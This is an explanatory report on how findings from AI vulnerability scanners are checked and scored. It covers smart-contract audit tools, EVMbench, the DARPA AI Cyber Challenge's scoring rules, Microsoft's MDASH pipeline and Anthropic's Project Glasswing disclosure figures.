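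The CrossAudit experiments also tested a filter in which other AI agents debate each of CREED's findings. Overhead fell to 2.8, but recall fell from 78% to 36%. The filter kept about 50 findings, which covered 18 of the known vulnerabilities. Reading only the first finding for each function would also have meant reading 50 findings, but would have covered 23 of the vulnerabilities.

All these figures come from functions known to be vulnerable, but most functions in a real codebase are clean. Suppose one function in 100 is flawed and CREED reports at least one finding for every function. Someone who read only the first finding for each function would read about 217 findings, at a cost of about $13,000, for each known vulnerability found. A team would then need to choose which functions to scan, or test the findings automatically before anyone reads them, unless CREED reports far fewer findings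 on clean code or many of the extra findings are real.

Some of CREED's misses resemble the ambiguous cases in Dong's study. In one application, users who weren't allowed to download a file could still share it. The code checked for permission to share, but the application's rules also required permission to download, which general security practice doesn't. Liu and Böhme suggest giving the auditor the application's security policy so that it can recognise such violations.

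## Smart-contract audits

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The contract can hold money and pay it out by its own rules. Developers usually can't edit the code after deploying it, though some projects build in a way to replace it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), open-source contracts routinely hold more than $100 billion in crypto assets.

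One small mistake can lose much of that money at once. *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker took about $60 million in 2016 from The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The contract had a reentrancy bug: it paid out a withdrawal before reducing the user's balance, so the attacker could repeatedly request another withdrawal while the previous one was still in progress. Ethereum's community responded with a controversial split of the blockchain.

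Losses of this size push the lower threshold of the two-threshold rule close to zero. If a flaw would lose $6 million and a check costs $60, a finding is worth checking even if it has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real. A false alarm before deployment wastes some of an auditor's time, but most thefts are irreversible.

### From the 2023 trials to current models

The security firm Trail of Bits spent four months trying to build OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model rather than the later agent and reviewer of the same name, into its contract audits. *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023) reports good results on small examples and poor ones on larger contracts. In a test for arithmetic overflow, the model found the flaw in 10 of 11 small examples, with one false alarm. On five larger contracts it reported 12 overflows, six of them false. It tended to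 answer yes to the auditors' questions, and it couldn't filter out an existing static analyser's false alarms. The firm decided that the technology wasn't ready. In early academic work, GPT-4's precision was about 30% when it had to give the right reason as well as the right verdict.

The auditing firm Dedaub gave AI agents the code from eight of its past audits, without the reports, and compared the agents' findings with those reports. *AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, 2026) reports that on the six audits of code in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, the median agent found 45% of the serious bugs, up from 23% in June 2026, about four months earlier. Given a single short prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each beat every specialised pipeline that Dedaub had tested in June.

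The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed. Adding these to the 61 in the original reports gives a fairer comparison, because it counts the bugs missed by the auditors as well as those missed by the agents.

| Severity | Serious bugs known after the test | Found by the auditors | Found by at least one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| High | 16 | 14 | 13 |
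| Medium | 53 | 39 | 29 |
| All | 77 | 61 (79%) | 48 (62%) |

The last column pools the findings of every agent, so a team would have to run all the agents and check everything they report to get that coverage. Dedaub, which sells human audits, ran each agent only once. The auditors worked without AI, so the test doesn't measure what auditors and agents can find together.

### Audit contests as an answer key

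Most research on these tools uses the flaws confirmed in audit contests as its answer key. A project publishes its code and offers prize money, and independent auditors search for flaws during a fixed period. Judges then decide which submissions are valid and how severe each flaw is. An invalid submission earns nothing and doesn't appear in the final list of confirmed flaws.

Because many people search the same code in an audit contest, the resulting list of confirmed flaws is probably more complete than one firm's report. But it omits any flaw that every entrant missed. A benchmark built only from this list also leaves out the rejected submissions. It can show whether a tool found the known flaws, but someone has to examine each extra finding to learn whether it is a false alarm or a new flaw.

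A contest ranking is a poor measure of a tool's coverage or precision. In *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*, Hu, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe entering their AI auditor, Heimdallr, in three live contests on the platform Sherlock, where it produced 131 findings. In the only contest with final results, they submitted only the finding with the highest confidence. The judges confirmed it as a high-severity flaw, and Heimdallr ranked about 19th of 548 entrants. The ranking is based on that one finding, so it gives no information about the findings they held back.

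### Heimdallr's verification step

Heimdallr splits a project into groups of related functions and has a language model propose possible flaws in each, under hostile assumptions such as an attacker with almost unlimited borrowed money. A verifier then filters the proposals in three steps:

1. It rereads each one in the context of the whole project. A function may be open to reentrancy when read alone, for instance, but safe because its only caller blocks repeated calls.
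2. It merges findings with the same cause and keeps the one with the highest confidence, with the other routes to the flaw attached.
3. It discards findings that depend on someone or something outside the contract misbehaving, such as a dishonest developer or a faulty price feed.

Hu and colleagues tested Heimdallr on 30 Sherlock contests with and without the verifier. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, using half an hour per check.

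| Model | Recall without and with verifier | Precision without and with verifier | Checking saved per real flaw dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% → 79% | 23% → 53% | about 9 hours |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% → 62% | 14% → 51% | about 11 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% → 57% | 31% → 68% | about 6 hours |
| GPT-oss-120B | 45% → 35% | 37% → 63% | about 3 hours |

Heimdallr reaches the 92% detection rate given in the paper's abstract only when it runs without the verifier, and more than three quarters of its findings are then false.

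Hu and colleagues consider the lost recall acceptable because 92% of the real flaws that the verifier dropped were of medium or low severity, 8% were high and none were critical. If checking costs $120 an hour, the Sonnet version saves about $1,100 for each real flaw it drops. That may be worthwhile for a low-severity bug. But if 8% of its dropped flaws are high-severity, it saves about $13,600 for each high-severity flaw dropped, which is very little for a contract that holds millions.

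The third step also drops a class of findings, like the exclusion list in Anthropic's security-review action. Heimdallr correctly explained 17 of 20 large real attacks that occurred after June 2025. The three it missed relied on components outside the blockchain or on manipulating external price feeds. Hu and colleagues attribute these misses to material outside the code they supplied. But even if the model had suspected such an attack, the verifier might have discarded the finding.

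### EVMbench and what a recall-only score rewards

OpenAI built the benchmark EVMbench with the crypto investment firm Paradigm and released it in February 2026. It contains about 120 serious vulnerabilities from 40 audits, mostly contests on the platform Code4rena. In its detection task, an agent reads a codebase and writes a report, and a language model checks whether the report describes each known vulnerability. One score is the share of known vulnerabilities the report describes, and a second weights each vulnerability by the prize money awarded for it.

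The agent loses no points for extra findings, whereas the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge penalised wrong reports. OpenAI explains that it cannot reliably tell whether an extra finding is false or a real flaw that the human auditors missed. That is a reasonable ground for not deducting points, but without deductions an agent can raise its score by reporting everything it suspects.

Suppose one agent finds 54 of the 120 vulnerabilities with 100 findings, and another finds the same 54 and three more with 2,000 findings. The second agent scores higher, 47.5% to 45%, but checking its 1,900 additional findings would cost $114,000, or $38,000 for each extra vulnerability. That could still be worthwhile for a contract holding millions, but the score doesn't reflect the cost.

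*Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026) tested an older detector that had 100% recall on two kinds of flaw because it flagged most contracts, but only 22% of its flags were right. The paper proposes a detector with 81% recall and 66% precision, which would rank lower on recall alone. Scoring recall does discourage agents from stopping after they find one issue, as OpenAI noticed they sometimes did on EVMbench.

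When EVMBench launched, the best detection score was 45.6%. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested 26 combinations of model, software and settings in March, and the best, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 47.5%. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) later gave agents access to 83 sets of written auditing instructions. This raised GPT-5.5's detection score by 22.8% and its prize-weighted score by 43.2%, which suggests that the extra vulnerabilities it found carried larger prizes than average. All these models are older than the ones in Dedaub's latest test, so 47.5% is not the limit of what AI can find now.

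OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits contracts and is developing its own AI tools, reviewed part of EVMbench and judged that at least four vulnerabilities listed as high-severity in the answer key couldn't be exploited. One supposed attack needed a subtraction to wrap around to a huge number when the result fell below zero, but the contract's version of Solidity cancels the transaction instead. An agent that correctly left this attack out would lose a point. All four vulnerabilities came from audits for a blockchain called Tempo, not from the public contests.

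About 36 of the 40 codebases date from before August 2025, so the models may have seen the published answers in training. To avoid this, Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks that happened after every model they tested was released. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases with a usable result.

When five agents tried to exploit smart-contract flaws, all 110 attempts failed. A scanner that required a profitable attack before showing a finding to a human reviewer would therefore have dropped every real flaw these agents had identified. A smaller test of the faulty step would have been easier to pass, and later models are better at building attacks. Even so, a working proof of concept is better used to prioritize findings for review than to decide which ones are reviewed at all.

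### Two ways of combining models

Yuan and colleagues studied a different way to choose which findings a person sees. They trained five small open models on known flaws, had each examine 108 vulnerable contracts, and combined the answers using two voting methods. Weighted voting gives stronger models more influence, while the other method gives every model an equal vote and breaks ties using a ranking of the models.

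Yuan and colleagues conclude that tie-breaking gives a better top guess, while weighted voting gives broader coverage in a list of five. The result for weighted voting depends on how strictly one defines a match.

| What counts as a hit | Tie-breaking, first guess | Tie-breaking, five guesses | Weighted, first guess | Weighted, five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely similar description | 33% | 73% | 25% | 84% |
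| More closely similar description | 16% | 49% | 7% | 34% |
| Correct function and type of flaw | 40% | 60% | 9% | 56% |

Weighted voting has broader coverage only under the loosest definition. An auditor who needs to locate the flaw would do better with tie-breaking, whether the list has one guess or five. With tie-breaking, reading five guesses instead of one means checking 20 more guesses for each extra flaw found, which takes about 10 hours.

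Voting itself added little. The best single model named the correct function and flaw in 56% of its lists of five, compared with 60% for tie-breaking. The models also invented flaws or contradicted themselves in about 10% of outputs. Every contract in the test had a flaw, so the 10% isn't a false-positive rate, and the study can't show how often the models would flag a clean contract.

### How auditing firms use the tools

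Auditing firms check AI findings by hand, but they bring in the AI at different stages. The German firm SRLabs used AI to summarise and map the code during the audit, but had it look for flaws only after the auditors had finished, as a second reviewer. SRLabs' *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025) reports that about 80% of the AI's findings were false, and that each needed a manual review. The tools caught a handful of real issues that the auditors would otherwise have missed, some of them severe, but missed most of the critical flaws the auditors found. When the AI searches for flaws last, its false alarms don't interrupt the audit, and the auditors already recognise some of the real findings.

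Peng and colleagues recommend the reverse order, with agents looking for common flaws first and people then concentrating on problems specific to the project. This saves more time, but a team that trusts the first pass too much could neglect code the agents did not flag. On one EVMbench project, Claude Opus 4.6 marked a mechanism with a serious flaw as secure.

Dedaub's test has the newest figures on precision. Of the ten most severe findings that an agent reported per audit, an average of 4.5 matched bugs in the human report and 1.1 were serious new bugs. The agents rated most of the rest as minor. The gap between these results and SRLabs' much lower 20% doesn't show how much the models improved, because SRLabs counted all findings and Dedaub counted only the top ten.

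A proof of concept can make human review of a finding much quicker. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe how their firm's AI auditor found a critical flaw in OpenVM, software for proving that a program ran correctly. The AI supplied a detailed report and a minimal proof of concept, so the team needed only a very quick manual check before deciding to contact OpenVM's developers.

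Trail of Bits now also uses agents to build tools before its auditors start reading. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) gives the example of Miden, a system with its own programming language and almost no existing tools. Over six months, agents built tools including a static analyser and a mathematical model of the system. The tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. The work also produced 95 computer-checked proofs that parts of the code are correct, and code with such a proof needs no triage for the errors the proof rules out.

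### Whether a person should check every high-loss finding

Checking a finding is well worth the cost. Suppose a contract holds $10 million, a flaw would let an attacker take all of it, and there is a 5% chance that someone exploits it, for an expected loss of $500,000. Checking a complicated finding might take a full day, or $960 at $120 an hour. The check is therefore worthwhile if the finding has at least a 1 in 500 chance of being real. At SRLabs' precision, finding one real flaw would take five such checks on average and cost $4,800.

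Even a tool that raises mostly false alarms could pass this test. Hu and colleagues measured a precision of about 1% for LLMSmartAudit, an academic tool, on the Sherlock contests. If each check took a day, finding each real flaw would cost about $97,000, well below the expected loss. But it would also take about 100 working days, and Dedaub's audits had two to four people for 4 to 30 days. The auditors' time before launch usually limits how many findings they can check more than the cost does.

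Auditors can also use those days to read the code themselves. In Dedaub's test, they found 29 serious bugs that no agent reported, including two critical and three high-severity ones. Auditors who spent all their time on AI findings would have missed these.

A team could set aside time for independent reading, then use the rest on AI findings in order of probability multiplied by loss. A filter such as Heimdallr's verifier could drop low-loss findings but not high-loss ones. This depends on accurate severity ratings. Ratings are often too high, as Agarwal's agents found when they challenged them, and a scanner that rates too many findings as high-loss would fill the queue again. They can also be too low. Hu and colleagues describe an attack that took $128 million from the exchange Balancer by repeating a negligible rounding error across more than 65 tiny trades in one transaction. A reviewer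 who looked at only one of those trades could easily have rated the error harmless.

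## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and Microsoft's MDASH scanner

Some automated reviewers report a flaw only after triggering it in the running program. Anyone can then confirm the flaw by running the program on the same input, without relying on the reviewer's argument. DARPA, the US military's research agency, built its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) around this kind of proof. Members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, later helped build MDASH, Microsoft's AI vulnerability scanner.

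### What a proof of concept settles

Taesoo Kim, who was on the winning team and now leads Microsoft's FORGE security research labs, gives the example of a PDF viewer in the company's *From research to reality*. A static analyser may warn about a line of code that no attacker can reach, or about an error whose conditions can never occur. If a scanner instead produces a PDF that crashes the viewer, the file shows that an attacker can reach the faulty code and trigger the error. A developer can confirm this by opening the file.

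Many flaws don't crash a program straight away, so testers add sanitizers. These checks stop the program as soon as it does something forbidden, such as using memory it has already released. In AIxCC, a proof was an input that caused a reproducible crash in a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the software under test.

A single flaw can produce hundreds of different crashing inputs. De-duplication groups the inputs that trigger the same flaw, so a maintainer receives one report per flaw. AIxCC did this partly by comparing the crashes and partly by using patches designed for the known flaws.

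Under the two-threshold rule, a successful proof raises the probability that a finding is real to nearly 1 and takes very little of a person's time. Some doubt remains because, according to Kim, developers often respond to a crash report by saying the behaviour is intended and pointing to the documentation. A crash also doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do.

### The 2025 final

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest's code, records and design, describes the final of August 2025. Seven of the 42 entrants reached it. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The 48 scored challenges came from real open-source projects in C and Java and contained 63 known vulnerabilities. The organisers had written most of these vulnerabilities so that the models couldn't have learned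 the answers in training.

The systems could submit four kinds of result. Points fell over time, to half the full value at the deadline.

| Submission | Full points | Main reasons it counted as inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a flaw exists | 2 | no reproducible crash |
| Patch | 6 | did not apply or build, or fixed no known flaw |
| Verdict on a static analyser's alert | 1 | wrong, or replaced by a later verdict |
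| Bundle linking results for the same flaw | up to 7 | a wrong link (which also lost points), or a duplicate |

In the semifinal, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed. This held back systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at triggering them, so the organisers dropped the requirement. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against their own proofs and those from every team. A system could therefore earn points for fixing a flaw it had never triggered, as long as someone else had triggered it.

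The proofs also made patch testing stricter. A patch had to stop every known crash from a flaw, so one team's proof could show that another team's patch was inadequate, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out. But even a patch that passes may not fix the underlying mistake. Team Atlanta gives the example of wrapping a Java program's entry point in code that catches every error, which hides the crash but leaves the flaw in place. The rules prohibited such unrealistic patches.

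### What the accuracy multiplier rewards

The official scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) multiplies a system's total on each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. Duplicate proofs count as neither. A system that proves one flaw, patches it and correctly links the proof to the patch, all at full value, earns 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points before the multiplier.

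| Share of submissions that are accurate (r) | Multiplier | Points kept out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9375 | 11.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.5904 | 7.1 |

A system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points. Google would have switched off an analyser with that record, because its limit for effective false positives was 10%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to leave room to experiment with techniques while still penalising very inaccurate systems.

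The multiplier therefore rewards a good deal of guessing. Suppose the system with 12 points has a patch for a second suspected flaw but no proof. A correct patch adds 6 points, while a wrong one lowers r to 3 out of 4 and the score by about 0.05 points. Submitting the patch raises the expected score if it has even a 0.8% chance of being right. After three wrong patches, the next one needs about an 8% chance of being right to be worth submitting.

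While a system has no points on a challenge, wrong patches don't lower its score, because there are no points to multiply, but they reduce what a later correct patch earns. A correct patch after ten wrong ones earns 1.9 points instead of 6, which makes brute-force guessing much less rewarding.

Systems had little reason to guess about proofs, since they could run their own inputs before submitting them. Bundles required more caution because linking a full-value proof to the right patch earned 4 points and linking it to the wrong one lost 4. A system therefore had to be right more than half the time to gain points on average.

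All seven finalists de-duplicated their proofs and submitted them as soon as possible. Earlier submissions earned more points. The organisers scored the last of several duplicate proofs, so resending a proof near the deadline could halve its value.

The finalists also used suspected flaws they hadn't proved. Five had agents that identified and filtered candidate flaws, and four of these used the candidates for purposes other than building proofs. One team, Lacrosse, wrote patches directly from them.

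Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system Buttercup, the runner-up, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* gives Buttercup's accuracy as about 90% and its spending as about $40,000, or roughly $1,400 per vulnerability found. The company names accuracy as one of the keys to its success, although the accuracy multiplier would have reduced its score by only about 6% if its accuracy had been 50% on every challenge.

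Buttercup found at most 44% of the 63 known vulnerabilities, and that assumes all 28 it found were among them. The 90% figure also covers patches, verdicts and bundles, so it isn't Buttercup's precision either.

### How MDASH works

Microsoft announced MDASH in May 2026. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a system of more than 100 specialised agents that use several language models and work in five stages:

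1. **Prepare.** MDASH indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker could get in.
2. **Scan.** Agents look for possible flaws, each concentrating on a particular type. A general-purpose model also searches the code and, according to Kim, catches more than half of all the bugs, though mostly the shallower ones.
3. **Validate.** Other agents debate whether each finding is real and exploitable. One takes the part of a defensive developer and another that of someone writing an attack.
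4. **De-duplicate.** MDASH merges findings that describe the same flaw.
5. **Prove.** Agents build an input that should trigger the flaw and run it, "where the bug class admits it".

The debate in MDASH resembles Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote*, but an objection doesn't always remove the finding. Kim says MDASH can mark a disputed finding as less certain, and the later stages then put more effort into checking it. This is sensible because those stages can run a test.

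Microsoft tested MDASH on three sets of known flaws in Windows drivers. The last column shows how low the true recall could plausibly be, given how few flaws were tested and assuming they are typical.

| Test | Known flaws | Recall | Could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive, a private practice driver with planted flaws | 21 | 100% | 87% |
| `clfs.sys`, a Windows file-system driver | 28 | 96% | 84% |
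| `tcpip.sys`, the Windows network driver | 7 | 100% | 65% |

MDASH raised no false alarms on StorageDrive. Because Microsoft had never published that code, the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. But Microsoft ran this test only once, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

The other two tests used old versions of the drivers and measured only recall of flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years, so they don't show how many false findings came with the real ones. Microsoft also built its specialised agents by studying past vulnerabilities and patches, which could make past flaws easier for them to find than new ones. Microsoft warns that the results don't predict the same recall on future bugs. Engineers also used MDASH to find 16 new Windows vulnerabilities, four of them critical, which Microsoft disclosed in May. These are better evidence that MDASH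 can find unknown flaws.

The 96% also depended on people with specialist knowledge. Microsoft's engineers wrote an add-on that builds the log files needed to trigger flaws in `clfs.sys`. Many findings in this driver look plausible until someone tries to build such a file, and Microsoft describes a finding without a proof as "in practice, an entry on a triage backlog". A team scanning code that reads its own unusual file format would probably need a similar add-on to keep many real flaws from ending up on such a backlog.

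### Where MDASH lost real flaws

CyberGym is a public benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. Each system tested receives the vulnerable code and a general description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. MDASH scored 88.45% in May, about five points ahead of the next system. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports 96.5% for a rebuilt version. That score includes any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the one described.

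Microsoft traced each of the 52 remaining failures to a stage of the pipeline:

| Stage | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 8 | MDASH did not identify the flaw |
| Validate | 10 | MDASH found the flaw but rejected it as a false alarm |
| Prove | 34 | MDASH could not produce a working proof |

So in 44 of the 52 cases, or 85%, MDASH had found the flaw and then either rejected it or failed to prove it. A scanner that reported only proved findings would have dropped all 44. Checking the 44 by hand would take 22 hours at half an hour each, but a reviewer would also have to pick them out from false findings that lacked a proof.

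Proofs often failed for reasons that had little to do with whether the flaw was real. Some programs accept only complex file formats, such as fonts or video, and MDASH couldn't construct a valid file that reached the flaw. Sometimes the software took too long to build, or a crash on MDASH's own copy didn't occur in the benchmark's version.

Some rejections at the validation stage came from vague wording. In one case, the scanning agent correctly suspected a use-after-free flaw but wrote only that there was a risk "if" some cleanup code released the memory. The validating agents found no such code and rejected the finding. When Microsoft repeated the scan with newer models, GPT-5.5 named the function that released the memory, so the validating agents could check it.

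MDASH also triggered a crash in 23 of the 52 cases where earlier models had failed, using better models for scanning and GPT-5.5-cyber for building proofs. Whether a proof fails therefore depends partly on the model used, and a team that keeps its unproved findings can retry them when a stronger model comes out.

CyberGym is also an easy test of this method because every flaw in it has a known triggering input, so a proof is always possible, and because the system is given a description of roughly what to look for. In November 2026, Microsoft reported a result on CyberGym-E2E, another benchmark, which tests the discovery of real-world vulnerabilities. According to TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash*, Microsoft's newest security model completed 92.3% of 813 tasks, after the company excluded 92 others that overlapped with the model's training data.

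### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, described their pilot of MDASH on six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports.

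According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates after a Microsoft model had scanned the code. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE lab then checked by hand that the problems were real and worked out fixes before anyone contacted the maintainers. They spent an average of about two days on each project.

This work saved the maintainers a lot of time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 99 reports take about 50 to 99 hours. Reading every raw finding would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours, even if "thousands" means only 2,000.

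商傳媒 mentions duplicates among the remaining findings but doesn't say how many there were, or how many findings were false. One flaw may account for dozens of the raw findings, so the 99 reports don't imply a precision of 5% or less.

If all seven researchers worked full time on every project, they had 84 working days between them, or 672 hours, to check findings. Spending half an hour on each of 2,000 findings would have taken 1,000 hours. So either the automated steps and the removal of duplicates shortened the list considerably before the manual review, or many findings got only a quick look.

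By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached official releases. At least 56% of the reports were therefore worth acting on, and the true share could be much higher, since maintainers may not have got to some of the others yet. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time. The cost of a check in the two-threshold rule, h, should therefore include the maintainers' hours as well as the researchers'. A suggested fix reduces the time maintainers need to spend.

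### What proof by execution leaves out

A crash is a useful sign of a flaw because programs are almost never meant to crash, whatever their purpose. But many serious flaws don't cause a crash. The application in the CREED study, for example, would have run normally while letting people share files they weren't allowed to download. Kim names two types of flaw that remain hard for MDASH: side channels, in which something like a program's response time reveals a secret, and logical errors that violate a formal specification.

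Running a program can prove such flaws. For example, a test could sign in as one user and try to open another user's private file. But someone first has to specify who may open which file, while a sanitizer needs no such rule to detect a memory error. Flaws in code without a harness are also hard to prove automatically. AIxCC left five challenges out of the scoring because they had no harnesses, so its results don't show how the systems would have done on them.

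How much a failed proof should count against a finding depends on how often the scanner can prove real flaws of that type. Suppose half of the candidates are real and the scanner never proves a false one. With the earlier prices of $6,000 for a missed flaw and $60 for a check, the calculation for three invented success rates is:

| Type of flaw | Real flaws that the scanner can prove | Chance that an unproved candidate is real | Expected cost of dropping it |
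|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error, simple input | 95% | 5% | $286 |
| Memory error, complex file format | 50% | 33% | $2,000 |
| Logic flaw with no crash | 0% | 50% | $3,000 |

In all three cases, a person should check the unproved candidate. If only one candidate in ten is real before testing, a failed proof lowers the chance that a simple memory error is real to about 0.6%, low enough to drop it. The chance that the logic flaw is real stays at 10%, because the proof attempt would fail even if the flaw were real.

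A team could therefore report proved findings quickly, drop unproved memory errors where its scanner has a good record, and send logic flaws to a person whether or not there is a proof. GitHub Security Lab does something similar with a separate set of AI auditing tools for web applications. In an article reposted on Enggist, its researchers say that they verify the results by hand and that many of the flaws they report are authorization bypasses or disclosures of private information, which rarely cause crashes.

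## Anthropic's open-source scanning under Project Glasswing

Anthropic's scanning of open-source software is the largest documented case of AI findings going to manual review. Outside security firms have checked more than 6,000 of its findings, while GitHub and Microsoft's pilot ended with 99 reports that researchers had checked by hand. But Anthropic's models produce candidates about three times as fast as the firms review them, and Anthropic now sends many findings to maintainers unchecked.

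Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let organisations that maintain important software use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because of the risk of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software within a month. Outsiders can't check most of those findings. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. It had scanned more than 1,000 by May, and it publishes running totals for these scans.

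### From candidate to patch

Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability from Claude as a candidate. One candidate was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an attack that would let someone forge certificates, so that a fake bank website would look genuine.

On the main route, Anthropic passes candidates to one of six outside security firms, giving priority to those that seem high or critical in severity. For each candidate, the firm:

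1. reproduces the problem and decides whether it is real;
2. rates its severity again;
3. looks for an existing fix;
4. writes a detailed report for the maintainers if the problem is real.

The maintainers then decide whether to fix it and whether to publish a security advisory. The wolfSSL developers have patched the certificate flaw.

The table compares the totals Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November with those from 22 May. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) recorded most of the May totals. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the 2 November figures for reports and patches.

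| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after a firm's review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Claude produced about 640 new candidates a week and the firms reviewed about 190. In Pietraszek's terms, people could check about 30% of what arrived. By November, about 28,400 candidates, or three quarters of the total, had been neither reviewed by a firm nor reported to a maintainer. At the firms' recent pace, reviewing them would take nearly three years even if Claude found nothing new. Any real flaws among them stay in the code while they await review, just as they would if Anthropic had dropped them.

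Findings also wait after the review. The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the other 4,147 repeat known problems and need no report, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are waiting because of limited capacity. In May, some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to seeking agreement on a pace before it sends a project large numbers of findings.

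A long wait can also waste the review, because maintainers may patch the bug before Anthropic reports it. Garrity (2026) counted 18 such findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

### Reports that skip the firms

Anthropic has sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) directly to maintainers without having an outside firm check them first. It does this when maintainers ask for untriaged findings, and in some other cases that it doesn't describe. Anthropic notes that these reports may contain false positives, although it states in its disclosure policy that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding it reports.

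The direct route also let through many duplicates. In November, Anthropic lowered its totals for all reports, reports that maintainers had acknowledged and reports it had sent directly, after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its own other findings. It did not lower the total for reports that had passed through a firm, which suggests that the firms had caught most of the duplicates on their route.

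The size of the correction fits this explanation. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. The November total for direct reports was 3,225, and the company's public ledger then listed about 1,654 duplicates, which together make about 4,879. If most of the duplicates were direct reports, about one direct report in three described a flaw that Anthropic had also reported separately. Reading the duplicates at half an hour each would have taken maintainers more than 800 hours.

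### What counts towards the 94.2%

The 94.2% is the share of the 6,376 reviewed findings that a firm judged to be real. It measures precision under a generous definition of a good finding. It counts real bugs that someone had already reported, as well as "won't fix" findings, where the bug exists but the maintainer is unlikely to repair it, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the code. Google would have counted many of the "won't fix" findings as effective false positives.

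In a smaller test, penetration testers, who look for security flaws by attacking software, assessed 97 findings that Claude had rated high or critical in 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for a normal report, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The definition behind the 94.2% counts duplicates as valid, which gives 96 of the 97, or 99%. Counting only the 85 lowers the share to 88%.

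Anthropic says it relies on the firms' verdicts because maintainers tell it only later which bugs they intend to fix. It accepts that a verdict can be wrong in either direction and calls the rate only "one proxy for impact". It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though patches are slow to appear.

### Why the rate doesn't apply to the other candidates

The reviewed findings make up about 17% of all candidates and aren't a random sample, because severity strongly affected which ones Anthropic picked. In the May figures, Claude had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates high or critical. The firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates in all, including 1,752 of those rated high or critical (28%) and roughly 150 of the other 16,817 (about 1%).

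High-rated findings may be real more often than the rest if Claude gives high ratings to flaws it can demonstrate, or less often if it overstates both the danger of a flaw and the evidence for it. The few lower-rated findings that the firms had reviewed by May seem to have been valid about as often as the high-rated ones, at around 139 of 148. But 148 is a small sample of nearly 17,000, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose them.

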